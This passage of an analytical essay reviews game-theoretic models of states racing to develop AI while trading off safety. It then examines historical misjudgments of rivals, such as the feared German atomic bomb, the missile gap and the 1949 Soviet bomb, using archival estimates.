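A large μ means that states tend to differ widely in capability, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins. Risk therefore falls as μ rises in every case, but it falls more slowly when capabilities are public knowledge. In that case, a winner of any strength is reckless if its rival is close behind. When capabilities are private knowledge, a reckless winner must be weak, and its rival weaker still. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance of a close race but quarters the chance that both states are weak.

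Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information". Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that whether it occurs depends on decisiveness, *m*. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and riskier above it. The difference shrinks again at very high *m*, and the table gives the same risk for both cases when the better performer is certain to win. As *m* falls, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer wins the race. States that don't know their rival's position change their behaviour more slowly. The unknown case is never riskier than the private one, since a state that is as likely to be ahead as behind has little reason to gamble.

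Emery-Xu and colleagues also state a condition under which public information is riskier when the better performer always wins. With η = 0.9, the condition requires μ to exceed about 2.8, but the formulas behind the table give a threshold of about 1.44.

### A worked example of a misjudged gap

In all three cases, the states may lack information about each other's capabilities, but what they do believe is correct, including the odds. The following example adds a false belief to the model, so it is an illustration and not one of the model's results.

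Let η = 0.9 and let the better performer always win. The true gap is 0.6, so a correctly informed leader chooses a safety of about 0.67, and the disaster risk is about 0.33. Now suppose both sides wrongly believe the gap is 0.1. The leader cuts its safety to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the disaster risk rises to about 0.89. The leader still wins by a wide margin, so it did not need to cut its safety. This happens even if only the leader is mistaken.

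A worst-case assumption does even more harm. If the leader assumes that its rival has already caught up, the formula gives a safety of zero and makes disaster certain. Hurrying as a precaution against losing the race creates the danger, whereas a precaution in the decision rule has drawbacks but at least reduces it.

Underestimating the rival does not reduce the disaster risk either. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 and both sides believe it is 0.6. The leader feels less pressure and chooses a safety level of 0.67, while the laggard expects to lose and chooses 0.07. The laggard then wins, and the disaster risk is 0.93, slightly higher than the 0.89 with correct beliefs.

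The size of the harm depends on decisiveness. Solving the model's payoff equations for other values of *m*, with a true gap of 0.6, gives these risks:

| Decisiveness *m* | Disaster risk if both know the gap is 0.6 | Disaster risk if both believe it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Better performer always wins | 0.33 | 0.89 |

When *m* = 2, the mistake slightly lowers the risk. Luck matters so much that a laggard has no reason to gamble if it thinks the race is close, but it does have one if it knows it is far behind.

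States can also misjudge decisiveness, *m*. When they are evenly matched, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m*η), capped at 1. If *m* is actually 3 and both states know it, they choose 0.74. If they both believe it is 6, they choose 0.37, and the disaster risk rises from 0.26 to 0.63 even though they know each other's capabilities exactly. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks.

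### Laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, argues that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, states decide when to deploy a technology and can wait until they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while it is behind. Catching up then makes it more careful, which lowers the shared risk.

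A simple calculation shows why both hostility and capability matter. Suppose a laggard can either wait, in which case the leader wins safely, or deploy a system that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of winning. With the payoffs used above, deploying is better if η is above 0.2. If the chance of winning is only 5%, η must be above 0.67. A leader who wrongly believes that its rival is too weak to gamble may therefore fail to recognize when the danger is greatest. The model does not cover that mistake directly because it treats each side's capability as common knowledge, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out about an earlier version.

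*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can backfire. If states are holding back because the most powerful version is too dangerous, a modest improvement in its safety may lead them to deploy it.

### Models in which states can choose restraint

More recently, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examined whether rivals could agree to slow down in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of losing control, *C*, relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Another term, σ, represents uncertainty about the technology. It works like 1/*m*, so a higher σ means luck plays a larger part in who wins.

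Under their formula, if the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ = 0.1, neither state will break a mutual pause when *C* is at least 1.59. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers that threshold to 0.76, because greater uncertainty makes racing a less reliable way to win. With a capability gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, however, the leader pauses but the laggard still races at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6.

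This uncertainty is about the technology, not the rival. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture, based on Armstrong and colleagues' results, that uncertainty about the gap would also make a moratorium easier to sustain. The conjecture is plausible for a decisive race but less convincing for an indecisive one, where Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer than private information.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use a simpler game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that stays on the baseline path while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability *q*, which is below one half. Both countries will accelerate whatever the other does if

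(0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *q* = 0.2, so the left-hand side is 2.4. If *c* is 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 3, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is then the better choice only if the probability that the rival is accelerating is below 1 − 2.4/3, or 20%. A government whose analysts report 25% when the evidence supports 10% would therefore abandon restraint by mistake. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways to verify what the other side is doing.

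They also consider a version in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is 2 again, and that in each round before AGI a country gains 0.2 more from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one third. A country that overestimates how close AGI is may therefore accelerate even if it judges its rival correctly.

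Root (2026) finds a harsher outcome in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In its one-round game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome, while growing shared risks could make cooperation possible.

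### How well the assumptions hold

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main assumption is that more safety always reduces performance. This is reasonable for a delayed test or a slower launch, but less reasonable for work that makes an AI system more reliable, which can improve both. Where it does, a state that believes the race is close has less reason to cut safety.

The model also fixes each state's capability before the race starts. A real government that learns it is behind can spend more, recruit more scientists or steal its rival's research. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Governments also choose what to reveal, and sometimes bluff, as Soviet leaders did about their missiles. The paper lists these choices, and disagreement about decisiveness, as topics for future work.

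In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This probably understates the risk, because losing programmes also run dangerous tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, both states take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the unknown case, with μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and the better performer certain to win, giving both states' safety equal weight raises the disaster risk from 0.20 to 0.56. More competitors usually add risk. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for private information, going from two competitors to five raises the risk from 0.65 to 0.82 when μ = 1 and η = 0.9.

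The 2023 paper supports its account of information with four historical cases:

| | Small gap behind a capable leader | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The paper gives one example for each combination, with no rule for choosing them, and does not measure how much safety any state gave up. The missile race fits the model poorly because the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead, and the model leaves out false beliefs of this kind. The United States responded mainly by building more missiles, which is different from making each one less safe. The evidence of low risk in South Africa's case is largely that its secrecy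 did not provoke rivals into racing.

The evidence on decisiveness has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American scientists could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and their government spent far more and accepted greater risks. The paper attributes the increased spending and risk-taking to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, and greater enmity would have had the same effect.

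*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more direct test of some of the behaviour, a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

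Later analysis of 338 participants found that the rival's behaviour mattered more. Other things being equal, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, which fits *Safety Not Guaranteed* better than the idea that close races are the most dangerous. The result about position is less secure, because the effect depended on what the player had just done and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone. Because players could see their opponent's earlier moves, Fernández Domingos and Han measured how people react to a rival's actual conduct and did not test how they behave when they have misjudged its strength.

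## The archival record of two overestimated rivals: Germany's atomic bomb and Soviet missiles

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see their opponent's moves, which governments in a real race usually can't. In 1942, American officials knew almost nothing about German work on an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1960, they could not confirm any Soviet intercontinental missile site outside a test range. They overestimated the rival both times. Historians can now compare the estimates with what Germany and the Soviet Union had, and with when American leaders made their decisions.

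### The fear of a German bomb

The fear had a reasonable basis. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that makes a bomb possible. A few months later Germany started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports. Its armies then captured a large supply of uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy water plant, in Norway. Heavy water slows neutrons in a reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, German reactor experiments in late 1940 were comparable to those Enrico Fermi was running in New York.

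On 22 June 1942, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory working on reactors and plutonium, wrote to Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science adviser. Compton argued that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no access to intelligence on Germany, and he asked for more of it in the same memo. He arrived at 1943 by assuming that German scientists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. This assumption suited him, since he wanted his own programme to move faster.

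In the same month, the German munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the V-2 at 2 billion marks and that of all German wartime nuclear work at about 10 million. It also estimates what Germany could have achieved, based on the costs, staffing and timetable of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. By that estimate, Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944, but only if it had started an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. Compton's date was therefore too early even for a German effort far larger than the real one.

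The calculation is rough, because it applies American experience to a very different war economy. Historians also disagree about the German scientists. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that they worked as hard as their resources allowed. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that nobody asked them to. Walker and Popp's group agree that the German state never began an industrial programme.

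Roosevelt approved the American expansion on 17 June, five days before Compton's memo, so the memo did not start it. But the fear of a German bomb was older. *“Always” the Target?* (Makhijani, 1995) attributes to that fear both the first American research, in 1939, and the project's later claim on the highest priority rating in the war economy. There was also a reason to build the bomb whether or not Germany was building one. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that it would be very serious if the enemy got the bomb first, but also that using it successfully might decide the war.

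### British doubts and the Alsos mission

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not making progress toward a bomb. Britain had a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. British analysts could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, which suggested that he was not running a secret weapons project. They also saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require.

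General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon. But he would not accept this as a final conclusion until someone had explained away German scientists' early interest and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

Groves and the British therefore hardly differed on the probability, but they drew different conclusions from it. If a German bomb would have done a thousand times as much harm as continuing the project needlessly, the decision rule favours continuing at any probability above about 0.1%. Groves's test for dropping the worst-case assumption is harder to defend, because it required proof that something did not exist in a country his staff could not yet enter, and no reporting from outside could have provided that.

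The size of the American project was some evidence against a German bomb. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in mid-1944, and by the end of the war its uranium plants in Tennessee used close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. The more the Americans learned about what a bomb required, the less likely it became that Germany was building one under air attack without anybody noticing. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, seems to have changed his mind in the first half of 1944. In February he told a few congressmen that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, and in June he told some of the same men that it *had been* in a serious race.

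To find out for certain whether Germany had a bomb, the Allies sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, behind the advancing armies through Italy, France and Germany. The mission seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity, which a large reactor would have released. Groves's staff told its members nothing about the Manhattan Project that they could reveal under interrogation. In late November 1944, after studying papers found at the University of Strasbourg, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured most of the German uranium and detained the leading scientists.

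### The choice of a Japanese target

American planners began considering a Japanese target long before they ruled out a German bomb. The earliest known discussion took place on 5 May 1943, among Groves, Bush, the chemist James Conant, an admiral and another general. The Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings* record a general view that the best target was a concentration of the Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific naval base. One member suggested Tokyo, but others answered that if the bomb failed to explode, it should sink in water too deep for easy salvage. The committee chose the Japanese because, compared with the Germans, they "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it".

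The minutes thus confirm that respect for German science counted against choosing a German target. That respect may have been justified even though the fear of a German bomb programme was not, because a country without such a programme could still have had physicists able to learn a great deal from an unexploded bomb.

It is less clear whether the committee decided anything that day. The item appears under the heading "Decisions", but its wording is tentative, and it comes last in a meeting about heavy water, staffing and factory schedules. In 1995, Makhijani called the discussion "surely a blue-sky exercise". The summary of Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, states that Germany "had been de-targeted" in May 1943, a stronger claim than the minutes support.

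Later planning did point towards Japan. In the second half of 1943, the project's ordnance chief chose the B-29 bomber, which the air force never intended for Europe. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against the Japanese, and their note of the meeting did not mention Germany. Groves wrote in April 1945 that Japan had always been the expected target.

Yet Roosevelt had not ruled out using the bomb on Germany. On 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, he told Groves and Stimson that he was willing to do so if necessary. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* quotes Groves as promising, "We can and will do it." In an interview in the early 1960s, Groves remembered stressing that there were no B-29s in Europe and that German air defences were strong. Both accounts are Groves's own, given many years later. If Roosevelt did say this, he was considering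 a German target a month after Goudsmit had reported that Germany had no bomb, and his aim was to win the war in Europe, not to deter a German atomic attack.

### Why the project continued

The project accelerated after Goudsmit's report, according to IEER, the research institute that Makhijani headed. The report should have slowed the work if fear of a German bomb had still been driving it. But the war with Japan was still going on, and the project had become too expensive to abandon quietly. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

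Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came with the British delegation to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. He left in December 1944, and later wrote that he had no reason to be there once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and his superiors forbade him to discuss it with his colleagues. He thought that many who stayed simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

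Groves kept information in separate compartments, so many of the other scientists did not know how far the danger from Germany had receded. Their staying on the project therefore does not show that they had never cared about Germany. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, both told Makhijani in 1995 that they had thought Germany was the target until it surrendered, or nearly until then. The men who directed the project are better evidence of how people responded to learning that the danger had receded, because they read Goudsmit's findings and continued.

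The overestimate therefore mattered most early on, when it made the government move faster and attracted refugee scientists the project needed. It probably had little effect on the decision to finish the bomb. By mid-1944 Stimson was citing the German danger to explain money already spent, and a bomb begun partly as a deterrent had become a weapon for first use against a country that had no atomic bomb.

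### The bomber gap

In 1955, American analysts began overestimating the Soviet bomber fleet. At that year's Moscow air show, Soviet pilots circled back out of sight and flew the same bombers over the crowd several times, and Western attachés counted them as new aircraft. Analysts also used the floor space of Soviet aircraft factories to estimate how many bombers they could build, and projected 500 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives this account in *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a JFK Library panel discussion at which the historian Timothy Naftali described the air-show trick.

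The CIA's economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many bombers. This should have raised doubts about what the Soviet government wanted. Instead, Kaplan says, officials concluded that it had switched from bombers to missiles, and the new forecast for missiles was also 500.

### Missile forecasts and the missiles that existed

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They slowly lowered the estimate over the next two years. Stoertz noted in his review for the CIA that the estimators intended to make relatively gradual adjustments.

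*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares the forecasts with a later count of launchers the Soviet Union had deployed. The table combines the history's figures with those from the estimates already described. A dash means no figure is given here.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
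| | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | Air Force | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

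The joint forecast of Soviet missile numbers from February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, when American planners thought their bomber bases would be most exposed, but only four to five times too high for mid-1963. Until 1961 the CIA's estimates were much closer to the Air Force's than to the true number, so the contrast between a sober CIA and an alarmist Air Force is only partly accurate. The Army's and Navy's estimates were the most accurate throughout. By September 1961 the joint forecast for mid-1963 was correct.

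According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959 and the first Soviet one in January 1960, and the deployed Soviet force was never larger than the American force in those years. The public comparison misled people because it set the missiles the Soviet Union could build against those the United States planned to build.

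In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the figures now reflected what the Soviet Union would probably do. The change improved the estimates, but it looked like a trick because the estimated threat shrank just as an election approached. At a Senate hearing that month, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its "yardstick". The director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, replied that the CIA also had more evidence than before. After hours of hostile questioning, Dulles ordered a much larger analytical effort. Until then, only about ten to twelve analysts had worked full-time on where the Soviet Union was putting its ICBMs.

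### Why production capacity was a poor guide

The February 1960 forecast was based on factory capacity. Its low figures assumed the output of one missile plant, and its high figures the output of two. Suppose a plant can finish five missiles a month. In three years, one plant could make 180 and two could make 360. If the government orders only four, the forecast is too high by a factor of at least 45, even if the analysts are right about what each plant can make. The range from 180 to 360 reflects uncertainty about the number of plants but omits the more important uncertainty about how many missiles the government had ordered.

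The Soviet leaders had ordered very few ICBMs. Their first, which American analysts called the SS-6, was reliable but enormous. Crews could not keep its supercooled fuel in the missile for long, and it needed a huge launch site served by rail. In about 1958 the leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile with storable fuel.

American analysts missed this decision partly because they relied on their best evidence, test flights, which they could monitor closely. The Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, so they expected wide deployment, but the same rocket also launched Soviet spacecraft. In August 1959 the Hyland Panel, a group of missile experts who advised the CIA, noticed that testing was slow, with 15 tests since its previous meeting instead of the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme but still thought the Soviet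 Union could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

Analysts could check the forecast by estimating the construction it would require, and the result cast doubt on it. American contractors had told the CIA what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. From this, Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a Soviet force of about 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Spy planes had not photographed most of the country, which could explain why nobody had found the launch sites, but not why there was no trace of such a large workforce. By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, rated four more as possible, could not decide on twelve, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

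Beliefs about Soviet aims kept estimates of Soviet missile numbers high. Kaplan says nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. That would take hundreds of missiles. An analyst who reported a few dozen would therefore contradict both the forecast and the accepted view of Soviet policy, and even CIA analysts with no programme to defend were reluctant to do so.

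The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in two papers that year. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He may have known how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados notes that a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs, William Whalen, had access to the national estimates.

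Each armed service also stood to benefit from its own figure. A large Soviet force justified more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate furthered the services' short-term interests. But the Army and Navy had interests too, and their figures were the closest, so interest alone does not show who was wrong.

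British analysts made more accurate ICBM estimates than the Americans did from very similar evidence, some of it identical. The main difference was in their assumptions about the Soviet Union. But British estimates of the medium-range missiles that could hit Britain were poor for most of the period, while the Americans estimated Soviet medium-range launchers fairly well. In September 1961, new evidence supported the American figure of 250 to 300, although the Americans had wrongly thought the missiles were mobile. The Soviet government had decided to build those missiles in large numbers, so a forecast of a large build-up happened to be right.

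### How new evidence corrected the estimate

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes how Air Force analysts and generals argued that large numbers of missiles could be in the areas it had not covered. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Parkinson and Potter think the flight would have found launchers at both and might have revealed that a new type of missile was coming. Instead, the flights over Soviet territory ended, and the agencies disagreed more in the August estimate than they had before.

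In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December a second mission photographed Plesetsk.

A new missile had exploded at Tyuratam on 24 October, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Moscow announced that he had died in an air crash. Over the following months, CIA analysts worked out what had happened from agents' reports, a burst of flights into the area and a three-month halt in testing. Launches in February and March 1961 then confirmed that Moscow was testing a second-generation ICBM, the SS-7. This gave analysts a reason the Soviet Union might have held back the SS-6.

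Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed, although it would eventually be large. Inlow's reaction was that, after three years of urgent searching, the evidence for a big programme "really hadn't been much". But a single source was not enough to settle the question, and in June the agencies still could not say whether they had found so few sites because of Soviet secrecy or because there were few to find.

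Better satellite photographs that summer settled the question. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) credits the breakthrough to the U-2 and Corona. That is fair for finding the sites, but knowledge of the SS-7 and Penkovsky's reports helped analysts accept that a photograph of empty forest might mean there were no missiles there.

The new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61 of 21 September 1961 (published by the Office of the Historian), used the photographs to limit the possible number of Soviet launchers. The photographs showed three ICBM complexes under construction and a possible fourth. The most advanced, at Yur'ya, had eight launchers. Builders had started it in autumn 1959 and would probably finish in early 1962, so a complex took about two years to build and a large force could not appear suddenly. The agencies also had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was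 most likely to put ICBMs, so even if they had missed some sites, the force could not be in the hundreds. They therefore estimated 10 to 25 launchers, which they considered only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

The Air Force dissented partly because the SS-6 had been available for 18 months and performed well. It also cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force, which was the inference Khrushchev's bluff depended on.

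### Ten to twenty-five launchers, or four missiles?

Kaplan and Day both say that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs. The September estimate contradicts this less sharply than it seems to, because it covered every launcher from which a missile could be fired at the United States, including pads at the Tyuratam test range, and allowed for complexes that the satellites might have missed. The agencies thought Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers, though four or more were also possible.

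The later count of four refers to deployed launchers, though people often repeat it as a count of missiles. The agencies expected at least one spare missile for each launcher at Plesetsk, so the number of missiles may have been higher. The Arms Control Association gives a lower figure of two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, whereas Parkinson and Potter count four launchers in mid-1960. The sources may be using different tests of when a launcher was ready. Even the bottom of the estimated range, ten launchers, was too high, but an error of six or more launchers was small compared with the earlier error of at least 136.

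### How much of the American build-up came before the correction

The main programmes in the American missile build-up of the 1960s began before the missile gap estimates were corrected, and some began before the gap that is often said to have caused the build-up. The government had made the Atlas ICBM a top priority by 1955, and the Navy began work on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, in 1956. The Air Force won approval to develop Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile kept in underground silos, in early 1958, soon after Sputnik.

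The planned numbers for Minuteman and Polaris allow a rough test. John F. Kennedy succeeded President Eisenhower in January 1961 and asked Congress for changes on 28 March, six months before the September estimate. Each Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles.

| | Eisenhower's plan, January 1961 | Kennedy's plan, March 1961 | Final force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | 540 | 600 | 1,000 |
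| Polaris submarines | 19 | 29 | 41 |
| Polaris missiles | 304 | 464 | 656 |
| Total missiles | 844 | 1,064 | 1,656 |

Eisenhower's plans included about half of the final American missile force, and Kennedy's included nearly two thirds before the intelligence agencies corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles. The rest, almost 600 missiles, came afterwards, when officials knew that the Soviet force was tiny. Kennedy could have cut the plans once the estimate fell, but he enlarged them.

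The March increase also had causes other than the overestimate of Soviet missiles. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. Seven weeks later, Kennedy asked for ten more submarines. He argued that the country needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack, which was a sensible aim even against a small Soviet force. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the standard history of these decisions, gives more weight to campaign promises and bargaining with the services and Congress than to any calculation of Soviet strength.

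McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the factories to build many more, and the United States had to prepare for the worst plausible case because it could not be sure what the Soviets would do. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large a force. If he was right, learning that the Soviet Union had few missiles did not stop American officials from planning for a much larger Soviet force in the future. But McNamara was defending his own record, and his account leaves out the domestic pressures that Ball describes.

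The missile gap had a clearer effect on politics, because Kennedy campaigned on it. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, as Day shows from Dulles's letter to Eisenhower, though some of Kennedy's defenders later claimed that he had not seen the intelligence. The briefing is very unlikely to have told him that there was no gap, since the CIA was itself about to forecast 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. That October, Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union was going to be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. He had also argued for precaution, saying that in an age of uncertainty he would rather "err on the side of security".

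### The Gilpatric speech and the Cuban crisis

On 21 October 1961, a month after the new estimate, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. He listed about 600 heavy bombers, six Polaris submarines with 96 missiles, and dozens of ICBMs. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He gave no figure for Soviet missiles but made clear that Washington no longer believed Khrushchev's boasts.

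Kennedy's government wanted to strengthen its position over Berlin, where Khrushchev had been threatening to end Western rights of access. Khrushchev's main concession was to drop his year-end deadline for a settlement. He did so on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric's speech, so the speech could not have caused it.

The role that the exposure of the Soviet missile bluff played in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is more controversial. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that Soviet leaders were alarmed to learn that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet Union was. The bluff had given Khrushchev some of the influence of real missiles. Once it failed, he quickly needed real missiles within range of the United States, and putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was the fastest way to get them.

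The launcher counts fit this explanation. Khrushchev planned to put 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based launchers able to hit the United States.

The dates fit less well, since Khrushchev settled on the plan in May 1962, seven months after the speech. In those months, the United States stepped up its secret campaign against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and held large military exercises in the Caribbean. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on Soviet records and gives more weight than Hilsman did to Khrushchev's fear of losing Cuba. Khrushchev's memoirs mention both protecting Cuba and evening up the balance of power.

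Gilpatric's message was not entirely new. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the missile gap story, had reported in the *Washington Post* on 25 September that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen to well under 50. Gilpatric added the government's authority, and he spoke while Khrushchev was hosting a Communist Party congress in Moscow, which made the exposure more humiliating. Khrushchev already knew about the weakness and would have wanted to fix it anyway. The speech may have made the Cuban plan more urgent, but there is no good evidence that Khrushchev would have kept the missiles out of Cuba without it.

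An earlier decision connects the overestimate to the crisis more directly. In December 1957, amid alarm over Sputnik, the NATO allies agreed in principle to base American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Fifteen of these missiles, called Jupiters, went to Turkey, close to the Soviet border, and were becoming operational when Khrushchev made his plan. He complained about them repeatedly, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement that ended the crisis.

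## Other historical cases, from the Soviet bomb of 1949 to Ukraine and Iran

American officials overestimated the German bomb programme and, later, the Soviet missile force. In the years between, they underestimated the Soviet atomic programme, which produced a bomb almost four years before the date their analysts thought most likely.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA a year later, judged that the Soviet Union would probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts had named mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate.

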